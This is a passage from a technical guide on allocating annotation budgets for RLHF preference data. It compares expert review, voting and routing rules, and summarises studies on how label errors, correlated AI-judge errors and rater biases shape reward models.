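| 75% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 85% | 3.1 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| 95% | 5.1 | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| 100% | 6.3 | 11.5 | 9.6 |

If items are free, an expert who costs as much as four labels is just worth the price at 90% accuracy and clearly isn't at 85%. That is a small difference to base a budget on, given that agreement between the HealthBench physicians implied accuracies of only 66% to 85%.

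The accuracy of the ordinary raters matters just as much. If they are right 80% of the time instead of 70%, a 90% accurate expert is worth only 1.8 ordinary labels when items are free. On general chat, a reviewer who takes as long as the rater but earns twice as much would then be too expensive. On questions as hard as GPQA's, where non-experts would be right about 56% of the time and experts about 77%, an expert label is worth about 20 ordinary ones. That would cover most of the specialist range in the earlier table, even if a review takes three times as long as a label. The limits are based on random errors, so they are too low where raters share mistakes that extra labels cannot average out.

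The calculation so far assumes that the expert labels new pairs. If the expert instead reviews a pair that already has an ordinary label, the team has already paid for that label and the review replaces it, so the review adds 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48. An ordinary label on a new pair adds 0.16 and costs c + 1, so the most a review can cost and still be worth buying falls by one label, to 3 + 3c. If the alternative is more votes on existing pairs, a review is worth buying at a price of up to about 4.2 labels, regardless of what the item cost.

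In the running example, where an expert review costs as much as four labels, reviews are slightly better than more votes. The money for another 1,000 labels would buy 250 blind reviews, which would make the dataset worth 280 perfect labels. Spending it on votes would make the dataset worth about 270. Reviews and new pairs are equally good value when an item costs a third as much as a label.

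## Sending only selected items to experts

An expert who reviews pairs at random spends most of their time on labels that were already right. In the running example, 70 of every 100 reviewed pairs need no correction. Routing means using a rule to decide which pairs get another label, an expert review or neither. It can save money if a cheap signal indicates which labels are wrong.

### Expert review after a disagreement

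A common rule uses disagreement between ordinary raters:

1. Two ordinary raters label each pair without seeing each other's choice.
2. If they agree, the team accepts their label.
3. If they disagree, an expert decides.

When 70% accurate raters err independently, both are right on 49% of pairs, both are wrong on 9%, and they split on 42%. Assume that the expert is 90% accurate on every pair, including the ones that split the raters. The accuracy and the cost in ordinary labels are then:

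accuracy = 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.9 = 0.868

cost per pair = 2 + 0.42 × 4 = 3.68

Having the expert label everything gives 90% accuracy at a cost of 4. The rule costs 8% less but is about three percentage points less accurate.

In the earlier example with shared errors, the raters agree more often, so the cost falls to 2 + 0.34 × 4 = 3.36, but accuracy also falls, to 83.6%. Both raters are wrong on 13% of pairs, and no expert sees those pairs because the raters agree. About three quarters of them are the misleading pairs, where expert review would have helped most.

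The assumed expert accuracy is generous, since pairs that ordinary raters disagree on are probably harder for experts too. If the expert is right on only 80% of those pairs, overall accuracy with independent errors drops from 86.8% to 82.6%.

Even with the generous assumption, the disagreement rule is a poor choice for a team that starts with unlabeled pairs and pays as much for one expert review as for four ordinary labels. With a budget of 3.68 labels per pair, the expert could label 89% of the pairs directly and ordinary raters could label the rest once, which gives 87.9% accuracy. The disagreement rule does better only if a review costs more than about 4.4 labels, or 4.9 with shared errors. If a review costs ten labels, the rule reaches 86.8% accuracy, compared with 81.6% for the alternative at the same total cost.

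The rule looks better if the pairs already have one label each. The table compares what the team in the running example can buy with the money for another 1,000 ordinary labels.

| Use of the money | Correct labels gained, independent errors | Correct labels gained, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| More votes, with a third only after a split | 59 | 45 |
| Blind expert review of 250 random pairs | 50 | 50 |
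| A second label, then an expert after a split | 63 | 58 |

Many disagreements are not mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues found in MultiPref. A team that sends every disagreement to an expert will pay for many opinions on questions of taste. It can limit the waste by letting the expert mark a pair as having no clear winner and move on.

### Other triggers for review

Disagreement is not the only possible trigger, and the alternatives miss different errors.

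| Trigger | Errors it finds | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Raters disagree | Slips and knowledge gaps that only one rater has | Mistakes that both raters make |
| A rater reports low confidence | Questions that the rater knows are too hard | Confident mistakes |
| A rater has a poor record on checked pairs | Careless work and misunderstood rules | Occasional slips by good raters, and mistakes that good raters share |
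| The reward model is unsure or contradicts the label | Labels that do not fit the pattern of the others | Mistakes common enough for the model to have learned them |
| The topic is difficult | Knowledge gaps, even if all raters agree | Slips on easy topics |

Asking raters how confident they are costs almost nothing. Nguyen, Wallace and Lease (2015), in *Combining Crowd and Expert Labels using Decision Theoretic Active Learning*, cite earlier evidence that novices' sense of what they know can help decide when to ask an expert. Stated confidence is least likely to help with errors that fool people, such as those that crowdworkers missed in assertive texts in Hosking and colleagues' study, because raters who have not noticed an error have no reason to report doubt.

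Topic is the only trigger in the table that does not depend on the raters or on a model trained on their labels, so it can find errors that everyone shares. Suppose the misleading fifth of the pairs in the shared-error example all concern one recognizable topic, such as drug doses. If the team sends these pairs straight to the expert and uses the disagreement rule for the rest, accuracy rises from 83.6% to 92.2%, while the cost rises only from 3.36 to 3.42 labels per pair. This is cheaper than having the expert label everything, and it is also more accurate because two agreeing raters are more reliable than the expert on the other pairs. Real topics will not separate the pairs so neatly. If the topic still covers a fifth of the pairs but only half of those are misleading, accuracy is 87.6% and the cost is 3.46 labels per pair.

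To find out which topics are misleading, the team has to review some pairs on which the raters agreed. In the shared-error example, the raters agree on 6,600 of 10,000 pairs. A team that assumes independent errors would estimate from this agreement rate that about 7% of the agreed labels are wrong, but the true figure is 20%. Reviewing a random 5% of the agreed pairs takes 330 reviews and raises the average cost per pair by 0.13 labels. These reviews correct a net total of only about 30 labels, but the expert will disagree with about 26% of the sampled labels, when the team expected 16%. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, and the team can then check which topics have the most disagreements.

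### Choosing by expected benefit

Triggers for expert review can conflict. Three raters may agree on a pair from a difficult topic while another three disagree on a pair from an easy topic, and the team can afford only one review. Nguyen, Wallace and Lease compare such options by estimating how much error each possible purchase would remove per unit of cost.

Their task was screening abstracts for systematic reviews, which summarize all the medical studies on a question. A crowd label cost 1 unit and an expert label 100, and missing a relevant study counted as much as including ten irrelevant ones. The algorithm starts with 100 random abstracts that have five crowd labels each, then repeats these steps:

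1. Train a classifier on the labels collected so far.
2. Estimate the expected loss, which is the chance of a mistake on each abstract multiplied by how much that mistake matters, added up over the whole collection. For an abstract with only crowd labels, the chance of a mistake depends on the votes and on how often crowdworkers have matched the expert before. For an unlabeled abstract, it depends on the classifier's confidence. Expert labels count as certain.
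3. Consider each possible purchase, which is either five crowd labels for an unlabeled abstract or an expert label for one that the crowd has labeled. Work out the expected loss after each answer that might come back, and average these losses according to how likely the answers are.
4. Score each purchase by the expected fall in loss divided by its cost.
5. Pick a purchase at random, with higher scores more likely to win, and buy the label.

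Selecting difficult items produces an unrepresentative sample, which can distort the classifier. The random choice in step 5 helps to correct this bias because each item's probability of being picked is known, so the algorithm can give more weight to items that were unlikely to be picked. To save computing time, the algorithm considers only the 100 most uncertain candidates for each kind of purchase and treats the gain from an expert label as equal to the expected loss on that one abstract.

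The table illustrates the scores for preference pairs, using raters who are 70% accurate and err independently, and an expert who costs as much as four labels. Like the algorithm, it treats the expert as always right. It counts only the improvement on the pair in question, not any improvement in the model's other predictions.

| Purchase | Chance of a wrong label, before → after | Cost | Errors removed per label spent |
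|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, after a 2–1 vote | 30% → 0% | 4 | 0.075 |
| Expert, after a 3–0 vote | 7% → 0% | 4 | 0.018 |
| Three raters, when the model is 55% sure | 45% → 22% | 3 | 0.078 |
| Three raters, when the model is 75% sure | 25% → 22% | 3 | 0.011 |

Reviewing a split vote is worth about as much as labeling a pair whose outcome the model can hardly predict. Reviewing a unanimous vote is worth much less, unless unanimous votes have often proved wrong in past reviews.

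Nguyen, Wallace and Lease tested the algorithm on four collections of 1,664 to 8,071 abstracts. They compared it with buying only crowd labels, buying only expert labels, and sending an expert every abstract on which crowd workers disagreed. The algorithm did substantially better than these alternatives on the two collections used during development. On the two held-out collections, it was well ahead at small budgets, but the advantage did not last. On one of them, the other strategies that used experts caught up once spending passed the price of about 300 expert labels.

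Sending items with non-unanimous votes to an expert gave inconsistent results. It did poorly on two of the four collections. In one of these, about appendicitis, all five crowdworkers were wrong on many abstracts, so those abstracts never went to the expert. The worked example has the same weakness, but these raters were real. Using only crowd labels reduced errors quickly at first and then stopped helping.

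The algorithm's advantage may be smaller for preference labels, where both kinds of mistake matter equally. When the researchers weighted both mistakes equally, the algorithm ended among the best two strategies but trailed others earlier. The study also measured the quality of labels for a fixed collection, not of a model trained on them.

An expert's answer can also improve labels on items the expert never sees, because it shows which raters to trust. Nguyen, Duong and colleagues (2015), in *Minimizing Efforts in Validating Crowd Answers*, use a version of the Dawid-Skene method that treats expert answers as the truth when it estimates each rater's reliability. Their algorithm sends the expert either the item whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty about all the labels together, or the item that should expose the most careless or dishonest raters. It favors the second option more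 as evidence of such raters builds up.

On a set of 108 bird photographs, this method reached 95% accuracy after an expert reviewed about 10% of the items. Choosing the items with the most uncertain labels required reviewing about 50% to reach the same accuracy. On three of the test datasets, reviewing a fifth of the items removed at least half of the errors. The researchers simulated the expert with the datasets' correct answers, so these results assume an expert who is never wrong. The method should also help less in a managed team of trained raters, which has fewer bad raters to find.

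Nguyen, Duong and colleagues also compared expert review with buying more crowd answers. In one test, each item already had 13 crowd answers, and a review cost as much as 12.5 of them. Guided reviews removed every remaining error at a total cost of 15 crowd answers per item, whereas crowd answers alone still left errors at 100 per item. When a review cost as much as 100 crowd answers, buying more crowd answers was better. When a review cost as much as 25 crowd answers and the budget was fixed at ten per item, it was best to spend three quarters of the budget on the crowd and one quarter on the expert. This paid for 7.5 crowd answers per item and a review of every tenth item. With a budget of 7.5 crowd answers per item, it was best to spend everything on the crowd.

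The same study tested five real experts, who could see the crowd's combined answer as they worked. They made no mistakes when labeling the sentiment of tweets, but 8% of their answers on scientific articles were wrong, and the crowd was also wrong in all of those cases. Those questions may be hard for everyone, or the experts may have followed the crowd's answer, as reviewers did in other experiments.

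Neither method is designed to learn what kinds of items mislead the raters. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, propose training a separate model for this, a difference classifier that predicts where a cheap labeler's answer would differ from the expert's. Items with a predicted difference go to the expert, and the cheap labeler handles the rest. In principle, this can catch a mistake that all ordinary raters make, because it does not need them to disagree.

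Zhang and Chaudhuri identify a flaw in the obvious version of this idea. Whenever the difference classifier wrongly predicts that the cheap labeler agrees with the expert, the cheap labeler's mistake enters the training data. These mistakes fall on particular kinds of items, so they bias the final model, and collecting more data the same way does not remove the bias. Their algorithm sets a strict limit on missed differences and minimizes the number of expert labels within that limit. It also trains the difference classifier only on items that the main model cannot yet decide, so fewer items need labels from both labelers.

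Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that the algorithm saves expert labels if, for example, the cheap labeler agrees with the expert on some fraction of the borderline items. In the worst case it saves none. The proof assumes that a good difference classifier exists, which may not be true for a messy task such as preference labeling. *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (Chen, 2022) calls this assumption strong and offers an algorithm that needs neither it nor advance knowledge of the cheap labeler's accuracy. A preference team's difference classifier has to learn from pairs that both experts and ordinary raters have labeled, including pairs on which the raters agreed, and a random sample of reviews provides these.

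### Dividing the work between people and AI

*Skywork-Reward-V2* applied a similar idea to 40 million existing preference pairs, most of them written and labeled by AI. The team used AI models as the cheap raters and people to find out which labels to trust. It had fewer than 20 annotators, who were not specialists in every subject but followed a strict protocol. They had to check facts with a search engine and could consult AI models, but they had to make the final judgment themselves.

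In the first of two stages, people labeled one set of pairs, and AI models labeled another with up to eight similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples. The team trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones. The team then looked for new pairs that resembled each test pair, retrieving more when the reward model had done worse. If the reward model chose the wrong response, the team retrieved eight similar pairs. If it chose the right one with probability p, the team retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which gives four pairs at 55% and one at 95%. AI models labeled these new pairs, and the cycle ran eight times.

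The second stage used no human annotators. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the team kept the pair without further labeling. Otherwise, the team used AI models to label it. A reward model trained only on human-verified pairs served as another check. The final dataset contained about 26 million pairs, and fewer than 500,000 had gone through full human verification.

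The human work seems to have mattered a great deal. In an experiment with one round of the first stage, filtering new pairs with AI alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. A further experiment compared ways of doing the human work:

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new data | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
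| Also AI-written notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also the full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each version used a different sample of pairs, and the samples alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points. Sampling could therefore explain the gain from plain human labeling, but not the larger gain from the full protocol. A team may be wasting money on careful review if the reviewer has nothing to check the answers with.

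The project also measured how often each method reproduced its human-verified labels.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human curation and similar human-labeled examples | 93% | 84% |

The reference labels came from people who had used AI tools, which probably favors the combined methods. Still, the results suggest dividing the work differently from the usual split between raters and experts. The team found that AI models with tools were more efficient than its annotators for mathematics, code and specialist facts, and were often the only affordable option when the annotators did not know the subject. People provided the examples and guidelines that the AI models followed. The team discarded pairs on which an annotator could not decide, rather than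 sending them to someone more senior.

### When the ordinary raters are AI models

A budget example in *Skywork-Reward-V2* assumes $0.50 for a human label and $0.05 for an AI label guided by human examples, so even an ordinary human label costs ten times as much as an AI label. A team could afford ten AI votes on every pair, but they would be worth much less than ten independent votes because AI models tend to make the same mistakes.

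Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Using several providers therefore does not guarantee independent votes. Models used as graders also tended to overrate weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. For the same reason, an AI rater may well prefer a response that repeats its own misconception.

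To express the effect of shared errors as a number of votes, researchers use the effective sample size:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine raters are worth nine independent votes if r is 0, but only one if r is 1. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority label of 100 human annotators as the reference. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. Human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three datasets.

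A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Weighting the models by reliability, including with the Dawid-Skene method, closed at most 11% of the gap. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Some of these questions are ambiguous, so a model may have had a defensible reading that most people did not share. The problem isn't limited to this task, though, since Kohli also found an effective size of 2.0 on preference pairs.

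In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied preference pairs in more detail. Their three most accurate judges were GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, the judges were right on 92% of pairs on average, with an error correlation of 0.56. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, they were right on only 71%, with an error correlation of 0.60.

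These averages can be used to estimate how the disagreement rule would work if two such models were the ordinary raters and a 90% accurate human expert labeled the items they disagreed on.

| Pairs | Both models wrong | Sent to the expert | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 4.8% | 6.5% | 94.6% |
| RewardBench, if errors were independent | 0.6% | 14.7% | 97.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 20.8% | 16.5% | 77.6% |
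| PKU-SafeRLHF, if errors were independent | 8.4% | 41.2% | 87.5% |

On pairs like those in RewardBench, the rule is more accurate than the expert alone. It also costs less than half an ordinary label per pair, if an AI label costs a tenth of an ordinary label and an expert review costs as much as four. But on about a fifth of the safety pairs, both models are wrong, and the expert sees none of those pairs. In the example with human raters, the share was 13%, even though the raters' average accuracy was almost the same.

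A third model adds little. The majority vote of the three judges was right on 93.3% of the RewardBench pairs, about a point above their average accuracy, and on 68.0% of the safety pairs, three points below their average there. Weaker models can add independent evidence, because the leading models shared few errors with smaller open ones. A group of 11 large and small models reached 71.3% on the safety pairs, the best result of any group, but did slightly worse on RewardBench than the three leading models.

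The team can also discount agreement between models that often fail together. Hossain and colleagues tested a score that divides the number of agreeing judges by the square root of the sum of the entries in their correlation matrix. Three independent judges who agree score 1.73, while three with pairwise correlations of 0.56 score 1.19. Pairs with low scores would be good candidates for expert review. The score helped when many judges failed on the same pairs, but a different rule worked better when the errors were concentrated in a small group of judges. When the researchers used labeled examples to choose a rule for eight other datasets, plain majority voting came out best each time. They recommend measuring the judges' accuracy and shared errors on a small set of trusted labels before choosing how to combine the votes.

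Some companies already route work between AI and people. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for online retail product data that predicts whether each item needs a quick AI answer, longer AI reasoning, or a human decision. The company limits the number of human reviews. The system treats the human answer as correct, although according to the paper, people can be inconsistent, especially on subjective rules.

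That assumption becomes risky when the AI models are very accurate. In the RewardBench estimate, when two models agree on a label, it is right about 95% of the time, which is more often than the expert's label is. The team should still review a random sample of the pairs on which the models agree, to look for shared errors. But if the expert disagrees with the models, the team should check sources or ask a second expert before changing the label.

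## How label errors and disagreement affect reward models

Another vote or an expert review is worth buying only if it fixes a mistake that would have harmed the reward model. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of pairs, but even a few mistakes that all favor the same feature, such as length, can do a lot of harm.

### Random mistakes and biased ones

Suppose that a careful rater would choose response A over response B with probability s, and that slips reverse a random share e of all labels. A recorded choice of A is then either a real choice of A that no slip reversed, with probability s(1 − e), or a choice of B that a slip did reverse, with probability (1 − s)e. Adding the two gives:

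recorded share for A = e + (1 − 2e)s

If response A's true reward is two points higher than response B's, careful raters choose A 88% of the time. If 30% of the labels are reversed, A is recorded as the preferred response only 65% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.63 points.

| True score gap | Gap with 10% of labels reversed | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
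| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 |

Accidental labeling errors shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores for better and worse responses, especially the largest gaps. The better response still scores higher as long as these errors reverse fewer than half of the labels. More labels, whether on the same pairs or on new ones, make the reduced gaps easier to distinguish from chance.

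Now suppose A is better by half a point, but B is longer, and raters like length enough to add a full point to B. Raters then choose B 62% of the time, and the reward model learns to put B half a point ahead. Labeling more pairs with the same bias makes this estimate more precise without correcting it. Voting makes the error larger, because a majority of five raters picks B 72% of the time, which widens B's lead to 0.95 points. If the only problem were 30% random slips, A would still be ahead by 0.2 points.

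An expert who does not share this preference for length would choose A 62% of the time. But having the expert relabel a random quarter of such pairs would only halve B's lead, and eliminating it would require relabeling half of them. A better use of the reviews is to compare how often raters and experts choose the longer response. If the rates clearly differ, the team can rewrite its instructions or send the pairs with the largest length differences to the expert.

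*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* also argues that reward models are likely to absorb biases that raters share. It cites evidence from other machine learning tasks that a larger dataset does not reliably stop a model from amplifying a bias.

Balancing the prompts may not help either. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes raters who tend to favor whichever response agrees with the user. Their labels can teach the reward model to favor agreement even if the prompts cover both sides of every debate, so that neither side wins overall. The paper conjectures that the effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did. A team could check this cheaply by having someone other than the prompt's writer label some of the pairs too.

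### Experiments with random errors

To test the effect of random errors, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept 79% to 95% of their original accuracy, and 13 of the 16 results were above 90%. The models' predicted probabilities moved toward 50%, as the formula implies.

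These percentages understate the damage because random guessing already gets half the pairs right. A model that started at 70% accuracy and kept 79% of it would be right 55% of the time, with a quarter of its original lead over guessing. If it kept 95%, it would be right 66.5% of the time, with about four fifths of that lead.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the labels with random ones lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%. A random label is right about half the time, so this is similar to reversing a quarter of the labels.

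Label errors can also distort a reward model's scores while barely changing its accuracy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed up to half of the labels in Bai and colleagues' HH-RLHF dataset and trained two reward models of different sizes. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average score gap between the better and the worse response halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The formula predicts that small gaps will halve at 25%. The correlation between score and response length also rose from 0.16 to 0.39 as errors increased, so even random errors can strengthen a model's bias toward longer responses.

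Wu then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses to 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random choice, and with half the labels reversed they were no better than random. Yet every reward model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a team that watched only those scores would have seen steady progress. According to Wu, a bug in the scores of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with AI labels, also went unnoticed for months, although fixing it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

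The effect of label errors also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model changed its preference on 40% of pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were reversed at random (44%). Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps changed its preference on only 23%. Mistakes on close pairs may therefore matter more than they seem to, although real raters would do less damage than this experiment did, because someone who guesses on close pairs still gets about half of them right.

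Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how label errors affect the language model itself. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They treated a large reward model's choices as correct, then added errors in three ways: reversing choices at random, making errors more likely when the scores it gave the two responses were close, or adding random noise to the scores. They then measured how often this reward model preferred the trained model's responses to those of the same model before DPO.

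Each additional ten percentage points of label errors lowered this win rate by less than ten points when fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, and by 20 to 30 points when more than 40% were wrong. Training still helped slightly with 45% of labels wrong but did harm with 50% wrong.

In the running example, a majority vote of three labels cuts the share of wrong labels from 30% to about 22%. Based on these results, that would raise the win rate by less than ten points. Fixing labels helps most when they are only slightly better than chance, but voting barely improves such labels, so a team that has them probably needs better raters or an expert.

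The three kinds of error did about equal harm at the same error rate. None was tied to a feature such as length or formatting, so this result does not extend to biased errors.

Gao and colleagues also tried removing close pairs, keeping only those on which the judge was at least 80% confident. This removed more than half of the data but still improved the trained model when errors were concentrated on close pairs. It did not help when errors were completely random, because the remaining pairs had the same error rate. A real team has no perfect judge to select the pairs, so it should expect a smaller benefit.

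The best training method may also depend on the error rate. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulated 40,000 labels, with 5% to 38% of them wrong. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but classification models' performance fell less as errors increased.

### How few biased labels it takes

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested how many biased labels it takes to change what a reward model favors. They started with up to 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and removed examples that contained the formatting they wanted to study. They then added a few pairs in which the two responses differed only in formatting and the label favored the formatted one. They tested the reward model on 200 other such pairs for each format. An unbiased model would choose the formatted version about half the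 time.

| Biased pairs added, as a share of the dataset | Model chose the version with a list | Model chose the version with bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The smallest addition was about 100 biased pairs, and the largest in the table was about 500. By comparison, Shen and colleagues had to reverse 30% to 40% of all labels before accuracy dropped much, though the two experiments measure different things. The biased pairs were also unusually effective because the model could learn only about formatting from them. In ordinary pairs, the better-formatted response may also be better in other ways, so each biased label probably has a weaker effect, but a real dataset may contain many more biased labels.

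The language model in this study already used lists and bold text often, and DPO with any of the reward models strengthened this bias, even when the reward model was trained without the added pairs.

This bias was artificial, but reward models trained on human labels have similar ones. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), people made small edits to improve summaries. When an edit made the summary shorter, human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. The model therefore favored longer summaries more than the human judges did. Hosking and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes a model's outputs disproportionately assertive.

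Flaws in a reward model matter more the harder a team optimizes against it. Stiennon and colleagues found that light optimization improved a model's summaries, but with further optimization people liked them less. Eventually, the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

### Errors in human labels

Nobody knows exactly which human labels are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets ranges from very small to nearly 50%. The estimate depends on what counts as an error, since people disagree most on ambiguous prompts.

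Two studies used reward models to find likely label errors. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) ranked pairs by how strongly reward models supported the recorded label. The bottom 20% made a new reward model worse, and reversing their labels made it better. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that conflicted with its reward model's predictions, 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of Reddit summaries. DPO then produced better models with the revised labels than with the original ones.

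Both methods were cheap and seem to have corrected more labels than they made wrong. But a model trained on the raters' labels also learns their shared biases, so flipping labels that conflict with its predictions can strengthen those biases.

Stiennon and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing doubtful labels usually hurt their reward model. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others, but including them still improved the model. Leaving out workers who often disagreed with others did not help either. These findings are compatible because a hesitant rater is probably right more often than not, whereas a label that several reward models contradict is more likely to be wrong. Low confidence is therefore a better reason to buy a second label than to discard the first.

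### What voting does to real disagreement

Majority labels make a reward model overconfident even when no rater has made a mistake. Suppose 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, so the model should score A 0.41 points higher. A majority of five raters picks A 68% of the time, which nearly doubles the gap to 0.77 points. With 101 raters, the majority picks A about 98% of the time, and the gap grows to almost four points.

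If the 40% had misread the responses, a larger gap would be more accurate. Voting helps when annotators disagree by mistake, but it exaggerates the preference when they disagree because their preferences differ. A team cannot tell from the votes alone why the annotators disagreed.

A soft label avoids the exaggeration by recording the share of raters who chose each response. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines it as an estimate of the true probability that one response is preferred. If a share q of the raters chose A, the penalty for the pair is:

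−q × log sigmoid(r_A − r_B) − (1 − q) × log sigmoid(r_B − r_A)

If A wins a 3–2 vote, a soft label sets q to 0.6, and the penalty is lowest when A is 0.41 points ahead. A majority label sets q to 1, so the penalty keeps falling as A's lead grows. Training on every vote as a separate example has the same effect as a soft label, as long as each vote gets the same weight. Soft labels can also handle ties. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), for example, counts a tie in MultiPref as half a vote for each response.

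Soft labels have two weaknesses. First, they keep mistakes in the data. If everyone would prefer A on careful reading but a fifth of the votes are slips, the soft label for A is about 80%, the same as when a fifth of people really prefer B. In the first case, a majority vote of five raters would be right 94% of the time. Second, soft labels are crude when there are few votes. If people are split 60–40, three raters will be unanimous 28% of the time.

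*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) tested a way to train on images that have only a few votes each. In each pass through the data, it used one recorded vote per image instead of a soft label, which is the share of votes each answer received. This worked better than soft labels when there were few votes per image, and equally well when there were many. The experiment did not include preference pairs, but a team that has kept its individual votes can try the method at no extra annotation cost.

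In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether training a reward model on every annotator's label, instead of only the majority label, helps it recognize disagreement between people. They trained models both ways on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref pairs with strong agreement, the model trained on majority labels gave the chosen response a 79% chance of winning on average, compared with 67% for the model trained on all labels. Training on all labels made the model less confident on both clear and divisive pairs, and neither model could distinguish between the two.

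A likely reason is that both models give each response a single score. Two responses get similar scores whether everyone finds them equally good or half of the people strongly prefer one and half the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model that predicts an average score for each response and a variance, which measures how much people's opinions of it differ. The training data included whether each rater had a strong preference, a slight one or none. The model flags a pair as divisive if the averages are close relative to the spread of opinion.

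| Reward model | Accuracy on MultiPref | Accuracy on HelpSteer2 | Finding divisive pairs in MultiPref (AUC) | Finding divisive pairs in HelpSteer2 (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 66.3% | 68.3% | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Single score, all labels | 64.8% | 67.8% | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Average and variance, all labels | 66.4% | 68.4% | 0.615 | 0.582 |

Guessing would achieve an AUC of 0.5. The new model was about as accurate as the others and better at finding divisive pairs, though still not very good at it. Even so, it could help a team find topics that need a clear written policy rather than another vote, such as when an AI should refuse a request. When the researchers used a related model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in a public benchmark, 42% involved disagreement over whether to refuse.

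### How three projects spent their budgets

Stiennon and colleagues collected many pairs, mostly with one label each. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected several ratings of each response and added human review. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues collected several labels per pair and used specialist raters for some subjects.

| | Stiennon and colleagues | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3-Preference |
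|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 64,832 pairs of summaries | 10,681 pairs | 40,476 pairs |
| Labels | Usually one per pair | At least three ratings per response | Three to five per pair |
| Raters | Trained labelers in close contact with the researchers | About 1,000 people in the US | More than 6,400 people, with specialists for science, code and languages |
| Filtering | Usually hurt the reward model | Dropped about half of the ratings and a tenth of the samples | Kept the three closest labels and dropped pairs with large disagreement |

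Stiennon and colleagues considered redundant labels but collected only one label for most pairs, so that they could label as many pairs as possible. On pairs with enough labels to check, taking the most common answer of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the raters had erred independently and the researchers had always been right, agreement would have risen to 81%. The shortfall could be due to errors the raters shared or to errors by the researchers, who agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

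If agreement with the researchers is a fair measure of accuracy, the (2p − 1)² rule supports that choice. A pair with three labels is worth about 1.5 times as much as a pair with one, so tripling the labels is worthwhile only if producing a pair costs at least as much as about three labels. Here the Reddit posts already existed and models wrote most of the summaries, so new pairs were probably cheaper than that. But between 8,000 and 64,000 pairs, each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points from doubling the model's size.

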